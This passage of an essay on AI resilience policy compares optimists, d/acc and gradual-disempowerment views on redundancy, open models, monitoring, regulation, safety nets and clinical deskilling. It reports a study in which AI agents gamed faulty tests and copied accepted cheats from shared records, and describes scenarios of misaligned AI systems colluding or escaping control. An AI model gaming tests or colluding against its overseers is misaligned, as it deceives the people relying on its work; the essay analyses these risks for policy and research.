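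Their argument is weaker where a second system is meant to catch what the first one missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this to software security, which depends on separate stages of building a program, guarding it and trying to break into it. If the same kind of model does all three jobs, it will probably overlook the same flaw each time.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

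AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also develop shared faults after deployment because they read each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents ran on six commercial models, but at least 80% of them used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the expected wrong answer.

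When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of all submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

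A shared record may destroy much of the redundancy between agents. If two agents each cheat 4% of the time, independently, both cheat 0.16% of the time. If the second agent sees in the record that the first agent's cheat was accepted, and then cheats 94% of the time, both cheat about 3.8% of the time, more than 20 times as often.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat may still spread because it shows agents how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% if it was labelled "accepted". Vaid suggests that systems accept work only after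 it passes hidden tests.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' code and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% where planted honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

The results may not carry over to other work, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Models also differed a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A team that includes a different model may therefore be harder to corrupt. Relying on one company's models for this would be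 risky, though, because another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

### Spreading control

Narayanan and Kapoor propose spreading AI and the authority over it, partly to avoid single points of failure in institutions as well as in software. They want open models, competition between developers, and several regulators, which would ideally compete with each other. They also prefer control at the lowest workable level, including for safeguards. To stop fraudulent emails, for instance, they would rely on mail filters and browser warnings more than on a model that refuses to write certain messages. They are wary of letting a chatbot read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious, because this gives the system more access to personal data and leaves the safety decision with its developer.

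Adding actors makes a system safer if harm requires all of them to fail, but less safe if one failure is enough. Suppose each of three regulators has an independent 20% chance of overlooking a dangerous product. If a company needs approval from all three, the product reaches the market 0.8% of the time. If it needs only one approval and can try all three, the product gets through 49% of the time, compared with 20% under a single regulator. The usual argument for several regulators is that a single one may be incompetent or too close to the industry. That is a good argument for overlapping regulators who can each block a product, but competition between regulators could easily produce a system in which one approval is enough.

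Spreading control can also make it harder to act quickly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the AI 2027 scenario), gives the example of a government trying to cut off terrorists' money after an attack, which would clearly be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. But a bad government could also more easily use a few large banks against its critics, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry a great deal about that kind of power.

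### The dispute over open models

An open-weight model gives a hospital a backup that no supplier can withdraw, and it lets outside researchers study a powerful system without working for its maker. But nobody can recall the model after its release, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that openness risks releasing a superintelligence that nobody controls.

One failure is enough for an escape of that kind. If five companies hold a dangerous system and each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of it, the chance that at least one will in a given year is about 5%. With 500 holders, it is over 99%. This assumes that the holders fail independently and that a single escape would be disastrous. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the second assumption, since they doubt that AI will be that powerful by itself.

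Their advice to be ready to change course would help only with later models, because copies of models already released would remain on people's computers. Open release is therefore safest for models well below the dangerous level, and somebody has to judge where that level is before release.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. AI Futures Project calls it a straw man to suggest that safety groups want to ban open models and leave corporate AI alone. It points out that most attempts at regulation have exempted open projects, and it expects companies' own systems to become dangerous long before open ones do. That expectation looks weaker now that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

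### Buterin's case for a balance of power

Buterin doesn't think spreading power is enough by itself. In *d/acc*, he explains his programme by describing what goes wrong when people drop its defensive, decentralised or accelerating element.

If they drop defence, many groups build powerful technology without favouring protection over attack. This may prevent one group from ruling the world, but it leaves all the dangers he expects where attack is easy, and it does not adequately address the risk that AI will disempower people in general.

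Without decentralisation, safety becomes a reason for central control. Buterin cites a hypothetical in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret in real time. He also objects to milder forms of control, such as biotechnology developers keeping their work closed to public scrutiny.

Dropping acceleration means trying to stay safe by slowing technology down. Buterin thinks the lost benefits would be very large, and that restraint is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that restraint can work in some areas, citing the success of nuclear non-proliferation so far, but doesn't expect it to work forever.

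By this standard, an open model could be good or bad. If it helped attackers much more than defenders, it would bring decentralised acceleration without defence, and Buterin would have little reason to welcome it.

In July 2025 Buterin applied similar reasoning to AI 2027. In the scenario's worse ending, American and Chinese AI systems merge into one misaligned system, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. These defences needn't be perfect, because a high probability that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already held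 a powerful position.

This requires rivals who keep up with the leader, and physical security run locally by people or AI systems that the leader doesn't control. Buterin therefore thinks hostility to open models is becoming more dangerous, because defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. But he doesn't think openness justifies speeding up the most advanced AI, and he still wants superintelligence to arrive later.

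Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answered him in an online discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to absorb, join or crush their competitors, leaving no trustworthy rival. He adds that France, for example, could protect its power grid from superintelligent hacking and still lose a war against robots from the world's two largest economies. He agrees that building a single dominant AI is dangerous, but he proposes that governments regulate AI development together.

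In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden raised a problem similar to common-mode failure. Even if different companies develop their AI systems separately, the systems may all be misaligned and may collude to overthrow humanity. Tom Davidson replied that any one of them could expose the others in return for a reward, and that people can use legal institutions to make their promises credible. Finnveden favoured trying such deals but doubted that people would offer enough. The finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is some reason for concern, although choosing the same wrong answer in a test is very different from conspiring.

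### When competition is the problem

Kulveit and colleagues have a more basic reason to doubt that spreading power among competitors will protect people. In their account, competition drives firms and states to replace people, so adding competitors may speed this up. Suppose human reviewers cost a firm 8% of its revenue. A dominant firm with a 30% profit margin can choose to keep them, but a firm with 20 close rivals and a 5% margin can't do so for long once its rivals have dismissed theirs and cut their prices.

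David Duvenaud described a similar pressure on governments in his interview with Rob Wiblin. He argues that competition led to democracy, because countries that schooled their people and gave them a say in government became richer and stronger in war. Competition therefore worked in people's favour while they did the production and the fighting. If AI does both, Duvenaud expects competition to force any party in power to disempower the population, even if every AI does exactly what its user asks.

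Monopoly isn't a good answer, however. A dominant firm can afford to keep its reviewers but may not want to, and if it dismisses them, its customers have nowhere else to go. Regulation is more promising, because if every firm has to keep human reviewers, none loses business to a competitor by doing so. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that regulation can end races to the bottom. Regulation works best within one country, and Kulveit and colleagues think such limits will fail without international coordination. Competition between regulators would make matters worse, because a regulator that insisted on human reviewers would lose companies to one that didn't.

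### Suppliers, models and people

The hospital can back up its main prescription checker by buying from another supplier, but both suppliers may be selling the same model. It can use a different model, but that model may have learned from much of the same text. It can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, or keep pharmacists who can check prescriptions without AI.

| Backup | If the main supplier closes | If the main model has a hidden flaw | If the internet connection fails |
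|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier with the same model | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Another supplier with a different model | Works | Works if the other model doesn't share the flaw | Fails |
| The same model, with open weights, on the hospital's computers | Works | Fails | Works |
| Pharmacists working without AI | Works | Works | Works |

Pharmacists do best in the table, but they are slower and also make mistakes. They are an independent check only if they review the prescription before seeing the AI's result, because a pharmacist who first reads "no problem found" is more likely to miss what the AI missed.

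"Distribute power" therefore covers several proposals, and a government could adopt one without the others. A country could have a dozen competing AI companies but no pharmacists who can work without AI. It could also let hospitals decide how to use a model that only one company sells.

All three camps could probably support a rule requiring hospitals and other critical services to have a different AI model as a backup and a way to work without AI. They are less likely to agree on open release of the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open releases, while Buterin's support depends on whether a release helps defenders. The camps disagree most directly about competition, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend as a protection and Kulveit and colleagues regard as a cause of the harm.

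## Institutions that can notice change and respond

A rule that every hospital must be able to work without AI does little good if nobody checks whether hospitals follow it, or if a ministry finds out that they don't and takes four years to respond. Institutions adapt by observing what is changing, deciding what to do, acting, and then observing the results. The weakest step limits the whole process. Even excellent statistics won't help a ministry that can't pass regulations, and without statistics a ministry may use its powers on the wrong problem.

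### Monitoring harm and monitoring influence

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call for governments to monitor AI, partly because they see reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They find it striking how little anyone knows about how attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public record of failures, relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists did not hear about or did not consider newsworthy. Compulsory reporting of adverse events would fill part of the gap, as it does for medicines, and legal protection for whistleblowers would help when a company does not want to disclose a problem.

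Kulveit and colleagues would collect quite different figures. They want statisticians to report AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and what share of widely consumed content people create. In politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in the courts, policymaking and the security forces. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

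At one hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system wrongly refuses 2,000 claims, and staff notice, correct the fault and pay everyone within a month. At another, the system decides every claim correctly for five years, and staff gradually stop reading the files. A register of incidents would show a serious failure at the first agency and nothing at the second. Measures of human influence would rank the first agency higher, because people stayed in control only there.

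A government that promises to monitor AI could therefore satisfy one camp and ignore the other. New York is about to do roughly that. From 1 January 2027, its RAISE Act will require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, within 72 hours. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A hundred agencies could hand their decisions to AI without causing an incident that developers would have to report. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers may not learn much about harms either.

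Influence is harder to measure than harm, and the proposed figures need work before a statistics office could use them. A hypothetical accountancy firm earns $10 million a year and pays $6 million in wages. It replaces half its staff with AI software that costs $500,000 a year, which cuts wages by $3 million. AI then accounts for 5% of revenue if measured by what the firm pays for it, but 30% if measured by the wages it replaced. If competition between software suppliers cuts the price to $50,000, the first figure drops to 0.5%, although the software does as much work as before.

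Narayanan and Kapoor expect prices to fall in this way once machines can do a task. AI's share of GDP could therefore stay reassuringly low while AI did most of the work. Labour's share might be a better warning sign, since it fell by half in this example. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been about 60% of American GDP for more than a century. A large and lasting fall would therefore stand out, though it could have causes other than AI.

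Counting the decisions AI makes can also misrepresent how much control people have. If a bank's AI makes all 10,000 of its lending decisions, and staff check 500 of them at random and can reverse any of them, Kulveit and colleagues' measure would probably record that AI makes every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this human control, provided the checks work. They warn against laws that treat a decision as either automated or not, because such laws put the same burden on this bank as on one with no oversight at all. If the bank instead paid a clerk to click "approve" 10,000 times, the official figures might show that people made every decision, and neither camp would trust those figures.

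It might be better to measure how often people catch deliberately planted errors. Airport security managers already do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. If the bank's staff catch 45 of 50 planted errors one year and 20 of 50 five years later, they have lost much of their control, whatever share of the decisions they formally make. The test would also show whether audits and monitoring work as well as optimists hope.

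The complexity of legislation seems to be the weakest of the proposed measures. Most people couldn't follow tax law long before AI, and many now ask chatbots to explain it, as Narayanan and Kapoor note. A good chatbot may help people cope with rules they can't check for themselves, so people's influence could either rise or fall as laws get longer. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure them against.

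The two camps share some interests here. Narayanan and Kapoor want adoption figures to distinguish AI that assists people from AI that replaces them, and trivial tasks from consequential ones. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful assistance from a loss of human influence as an open research question. A regular survey of how hospitals, courts and banks make their most important decisions would be useful to both camps.

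### What optimists and takeover theorists would decide together

The optimists and a group of pessimists listed what they agree on, including policy and some forecasts for the next few years, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. The pessimists, who wrote the AI 2027 scenario, form a fourth camp. They mainly fear a rapid takeover, in which AI automates AI research, improves very quickly and escapes human control. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who found the old Linux flaw with Claude Code, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft. The article grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised not to find any.

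They agree on these policies, among others:

- Today's AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decision-making.
- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and should publish detailed reasons for believing that their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should regularly evaluate AI systems during training and at the end of it.
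- Whistleblowers should have stronger legal protection, and so should outside researchers who study safety.
- Governments should have enough technical expertise to follow what AI can do and how widely people use it.

The agreement is practical, since a legislator could turn most of the list into a bill. But its supporters might withdraw their support at different times. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, after rigorous proof that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Such proof wouldn't reassure Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence even if each AI system does what it was told. The rule on critical systems could therefore lapse when Kulveit and colleagues think it matters most.

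Kulveit and colleagues want much the same rule. They propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in some fields, and restrictions on AI's ownership of assets and participation in markets. They regard all of these as stopgaps, partly because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

Kulveit and colleagues would probably hesitate over another item in the joint statement, that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. In the statement, this means that people benefit from useful products, learn about AI's weaknesses and get better defences. Kulveit and colleagues could accept all that and still worry that AI spreads partly by replacing people. The ban on AI control also doesn't cover advice, so a minister could sign whatever an AI system recommends without breaking the ban, because the minister keeps formal control of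 the decision.

For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen people's side of the loop by making democratic processes faster, more representative and more robust. A parliament that needs 18 months to pass a law will struggle to steer an agency that changes its software every three months, because the agency will have changed it six times by the time the law passes.

However, speed and representation can conflict. A government that closes a public consultation after two weeks will mostly hear from organisations with lobbyists. Listening to ordinary people takes longer. An Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens spent about five months on abortion law in 2016 and 2017, and voters decided the question in a referendum more than a year later. The process was widely admired, but it would be slow for a question about software.

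One proposal is to give people AI delegates that argue for their interests and can keep up with other AI systems. The joint statement is compatible with delegates that only argue, but letting them vote would bring AI into government decision-making, which the statement opposes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving voters more power through direct democracy might also serve people worse in the long run, because whatever distorted the culture would pass more easily into law. For example, if AI systems produced most of what people read, a quick national vote could mainly reflect what those systems had made popular.

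### Why governments neglect resilience

In a May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor offered an explanation for why governments do so little about resilience. Resilience requires many people to act. Congress must pass laws and find money, agencies must work together, and somebody must build early warning systems and get information quickly to the organisations that need to defend themselves. Over decades, the United States has accumulated so many veto points and so much procedure that its government does this sort of work badly. Restricting AI companies, by contrast, can take a single decision by the president. It is also morally satisfying, because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

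Each additional veto point makes a measure less likely to pass. If a measure needs the consent of seven committees, agencies and chambers, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, it passes 21% of the time. With four such bodies, it passes 41% of the time. Removing veto points would also help bad measures pass. People who fear a loss of human influence have a further reason for caution, since each veto point is also a place where a person can refuse. Setting each body a deadline for its objections might be safer than removing its right to object.

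Narayanan and Kapoor noted that even transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which optimists and pessimists both support, had led to no concrete federal action. Events since then mostly fit their explanation. An executive order in June asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for testing before release and ruled out compulsory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Axios reported in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that the order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that had been testing models since the Biden administration. Excluding the people with the most experience seems unlikely to help the government build expertise.

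Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *The strongest AI bills yet* that six months later the administration was in effect already operating an approval system. If they are right, the executive went from ruling out compulsory approval to practising it, and Congress legislated for neither position. That is the kind of shortcut Narayanan and Kapoor described. It shows that the American government can act quickly on AI, but another president could abandon the system just as quickly.

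Staff shortages are a separate problem. The US Tech Force, which the government launched in December 2025 and has used to recruit cybersecurity specialists, had hired only ten people by the following June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that New York's office made that hire in September, less than four months before developers would have to start sending it reports. Requiring a company to report within 72 hours does little good if the office has nobody qualified to read the report.

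Governments could use AI to make up for staff shortages, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to adopt it neither too quickly nor too slowly. New York City moved too fast when it released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. If an agency moves too slowly, people may take their questions to private chatbots, which are less accountable. But a state that replaced officials with AI could restore its capacity while weakening the feedback that kept it responsive. That risk is greater if AI decides which companies to investigate than if it only sorts incident reports and leaves the judgement to people.

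### Which of the agreed measures are law

In the United States, state governments have passed most of the AI laws. California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's takes effect in January 2027 and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois became the third state to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

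In Illinois, whistleblower protection starts in January 2027, but developers don't need a safety framework or an audit until January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reasonably argues that the three similar laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

States with small offices could learn more by pooling their reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that they use a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Resilience needs routine, cheap improvements like this, which people can make without first settling what AI will become.

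No federal law covers the same ground. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory, independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

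So far, the country has only a promise from AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit were completed much later.

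Three more ambitious bills before Congress in early December would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing the joint statement's concern with control. It would let CAISI require AI companies to keep specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues take this to include the power to stop companies from fully automating AI research. The bill would not protect human oversight in a hospital or a ministry, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

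The European Union has gone further, at least in law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems, including some that help run water and power supplies, to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. This is probably the nearest legal equivalent to the joint statement's rule on critical systems. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor find it credible that rules on high-risk AI are already onerous enough to risk a "runaway bureaucracy".

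Most of what legislators have enacted therefore helps governments observe AI, mainly dangerous models and serious incidents. This addresses the concerns of AI 2027 fairly well and those of the optimists in part, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want to know how people use AI. It does very little to address the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues, because the reporting duties described here would not measure AI's share of GDP or show a parliament how many of its ministries' decisions people still make.

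### When a safety net makes people more dependent

A state that notices a problem and acts on it can still create another, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. If AI takes over most work, an obvious response is to tax AI companies and share out the money. This would replace people's lost income but make them depend on the state for it. The state would also have less reason to listen to them, because it would no longer get much of its revenue from them.

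A hypothetical budget illustrates how the incentives change. In the first column, people work and pay most of the taxes. In the second, AI companies pay most of the taxes and people live largely on benefits.

| | People do most of the work | AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from people | 70 | 20 |
| Taxes from companies | 30 | 80 |
| Benefits paid to people | 20 | 50 |
| Effect on the budget if a tenth of the people leave | 5 worse | 3 better |

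If a tenth of the people leave in the first case, the state loses 7 in taxes and saves 2 in benefits, so it has a reason to keep people content. In the second case, it loses 2 and saves 5, so it comes out 3 ahead when they leave. The people who remain also have more to fear from a government that can cut off their income.

The same thing can happen with culture. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, officials have to decide what counts as manipulative, which gives the government power over what voters read.

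Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some of the measures this warning covers. They want stronger safety nets, compensation for people who lose out through automation, and taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. The warning has little force in the future they expect, where people still pay taxes and still work, with much of that work being the control of AI. Denmark and Sweden are among the most democratic countries in the world, and they pay generous benefits, funded mostly by taxing their own people's wages and spending. Safety nets don't seem to make a state unresponsive as long as it needs the people it supports.

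Even in that future, public funding would pose a problem for journalism. Narayanan and Kapoor count a free press among the foundations of resilience, but a newspaper that depends on a government grant financed by AI companies would have reason to go easy on both the government and the companies. A government could reduce the problem by giving every adult a voucher to spend on any news organisation. Editors would then depend on readers, although ministers could still cut the value of the vouchers.

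The simplest way to design a safety net that gives the state less power over people is to fix the payments by a rule, so that officials have no discretion. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, under a formula in state law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. An ordinary law evidently wasn't enough to protect the payments, and a constitutional guarantee would be harder to override.

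People could also own part of the AI economy directly. If every citizen held shares that nobody could sell or confiscate, the dividends would never pass through the budget. In the example above, the state would no longer save 50 by losing its people, and a minister couldn't threaten to stop the payments. Shares with voting rights would also give people some say in what the companies did. But the state would still have little need for its citizens, so they would regain little influence over it, and they would still rely on its courts to protect their property.

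Kulveit and colleagues suggest spending some of the revenue from AI taxes to subsidise human participation in key sectors. A subsidised clerk or teacher would depend on the state, as someone at home on a benefit does, but would still be at work to notice when something goes wrong. The subsidy would have to at least match what the employer could save by using AI, and that saving would probably grow as AI improved.

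These designs all rely on courts and legislatures that still answer to people, so it would be wise to adopt them while people's taxes fund most government spending. Both camps could agree to track the share of revenue that comes from taxes on wages and household spending. Finance ministries already publish both figures, so reporting the combined share every year would cost almost nothing. If it stays high, governments can strengthen safety nets, as Narayanan and Kapoor favor, with little fear of shifting the burden. Parliaments could see from a steady fall, well before anyone had to depend on the state for a living, that people were losing a source of influence.

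## Keeping human skill and bargaining power

"Human capacity" can mean an individual's skill, an organisation's ability to work without AI, or the bargaining power people have because others need their work or consent. A society can keep one of these and lose another. For example, the share of government revenue that comes from people's wages and spending indicates how much the state still needs them, but not whether they could do the work if AI systems stopped working.

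A hypothetical electricity company employs 200 engineers to balance its network, and a day without them would cost it $2 million. It installs an AI system to do the balancing. In case the system fails, the company keeps all 200 engineers, trains them in a simulator every month and sometimes has them run the network by hand. They stay as skilled as before, so the company can still manage without AI. But if they strike, the AI keeps balancing the network. If it fails on 1% of days, a day's strike costs the company $20,000 on average, so the engineers have lost 99% of their bargaining power.

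An organisation can also lose its ability to work without AI while its staff remain skilled. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. If a clinic cut its reading staff by the same proportion, it would have too few radiologists to read every scan during an AI outage, though each might read as well as before. To return to the old method, it would need 79% more radiologists than it had left.

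Bargaining power doesn't always depend on skill. Jurors need no legal training, but a criminal court can't convict without them. They have that power because the law requires their consent, and they would lose it if the law no longer did.

### Supervisors, tools and delegates

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change human work more than eliminate it. They predict that people will increasingly specify what AI should do, as well as supervise it. Specifying exactly what one wants is already much of the work of commissioning software. They compare this change to factories, where people once made things by hand and now program robots, check quality and deal with breakdowns. They also cite Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, secure loads and handle customers and paperwork as well as drive. Software will probably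 take over motorway driving long before these other tasks.

To prepare people for this, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote AI literacy and pay for workforce training. They expect companies to spend too little on these because the benefits go to everyone. If their prediction is right, people would also keep their bargaining power, because firms would need supervisors. But this holds only if people working with AI do at least as well as AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks are like that.

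In *d/acc*, Buterin asks developers to build AI as tools rather than highly autonomous agents. A tool might draft a contract and leave the rest to its user, while an agent might also negotiate it, sign it and pay the bill. Buterin would encourage tools by making users legally liable for harm. Users decide how to apply an AI system, and they would want products they could control if they had to pay for its mistakes. Some users couldn't afford the damages, so he accepts that companies that develop AI or offer it as a service may have to share the liability.

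He doesn't think tools will be enough for long, because people who use them by hand can't keep up with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster. He therefore wants virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and eventually brain-computer interfaces to connect people and AI more closely. The endpoint would be a superintelligence that tightly combines the two.

A faster connection wouldn't necessarily give people more control. If an AI makes 1,000 proposals in the time its user needs to consider one, the user either slows it down or accepts the other 999 without considering them. Buterin also notes that the leading brain-interface projects are proprietary. Someone whose thinking depended on a company's software would have much less bargaining power with that company than an ordinary customer has.

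Kulveit and colleagues are the most concerned with influence itself. They suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests, and requirements that people be able to understand AI systems or their outputs, so that they can deal with law, science and official procedures themselves. The subsidies they propose for human participation can keep people in practice, but don't make anyone depend on their work. If the electricity company kept its engineers only because the state paid their wages, the subsidy would not make a strike by those engineers any more effective.

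### Whether doctors lose skill

Much of the evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, when they were using AI for some of their other patients.

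AI may not have caused the whole fall. The two groups of patients differed, and Zhou suspects that the researchers' adjustments didn't fully correct for this. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier.

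A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
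|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the improvement among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. But 13 doctors are too few to rule out a moderate loss. Given the trial's margin of error, the experienced doctors' true rate after AI could have been from about 23% to 31%. The low end would be a fall of five percentage points, almost as large as the fall in Poland, though the two studies counted different things. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

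Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may fade once doctors work without AI again. That wouldn't help a hospital much in an outage, because its doctors would have been using AI until the system failed, which makes the Polish study closer to their situation.

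A hospital could still be right to accept the loss. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If doctors gain eight percentage points with AI and lose six without it, they find more adenomas overall as long as they have AI for at least 43% of examinations. This threshold is rough because the figures come from different groups of patients. But few hospitals would be without AI for more than half of their examinations, and most patients would benefit even if those examined during an outage did worse.

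Some skills may also stop mattering. The surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), he says that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need to, because the technology can deal with many of those complications. This is a fair reason not to preserve every old skill, but it applies only where the new technology can handle its own failures. An AI system that is offline can't, and Eric Poon, Duke Health's chief health information officer, says in the same article that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is not there.

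Hospitals have begun to add safeguards for physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). One option is regular work without AI. In an essay for Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Cultivating Human Agency*, innovation professor Alf Rehn calls for "craft zones" where people do this to preserve their skill and agency. In medicine, working without AI can harm patients. If doctors examined one patient in ten without AI and found adenomas eight percentage points less often in those patients, they would miss adenomas in about 8 more of every 1,000 patients. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this harm. Where a diagnosis isn't urgent, doctors could also write down their own opinion before they see the AI's.

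Sánchez recommends measuring how clinicians perform with and without AI. All three camps could back this. Optimists would learn whether human control still works, and d/acc supporters would learn whether people can manage when a system is under attack. Kulveit and colleagues would learn less, because a doctor can perform well and still have no say in how the hospital runs.

### Learning with AI

The doctors in the Polish study had learned their skills before AI arrived. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this kind of loss from "never-skilling", in which people never learn a skill because AI does the work that would have taught them, and "mis-skilling", in which they pick up the AI's mistakes. A hospital can send a doctor who is out of practice on a refresher course, but one who never learned the skill would need the full training.

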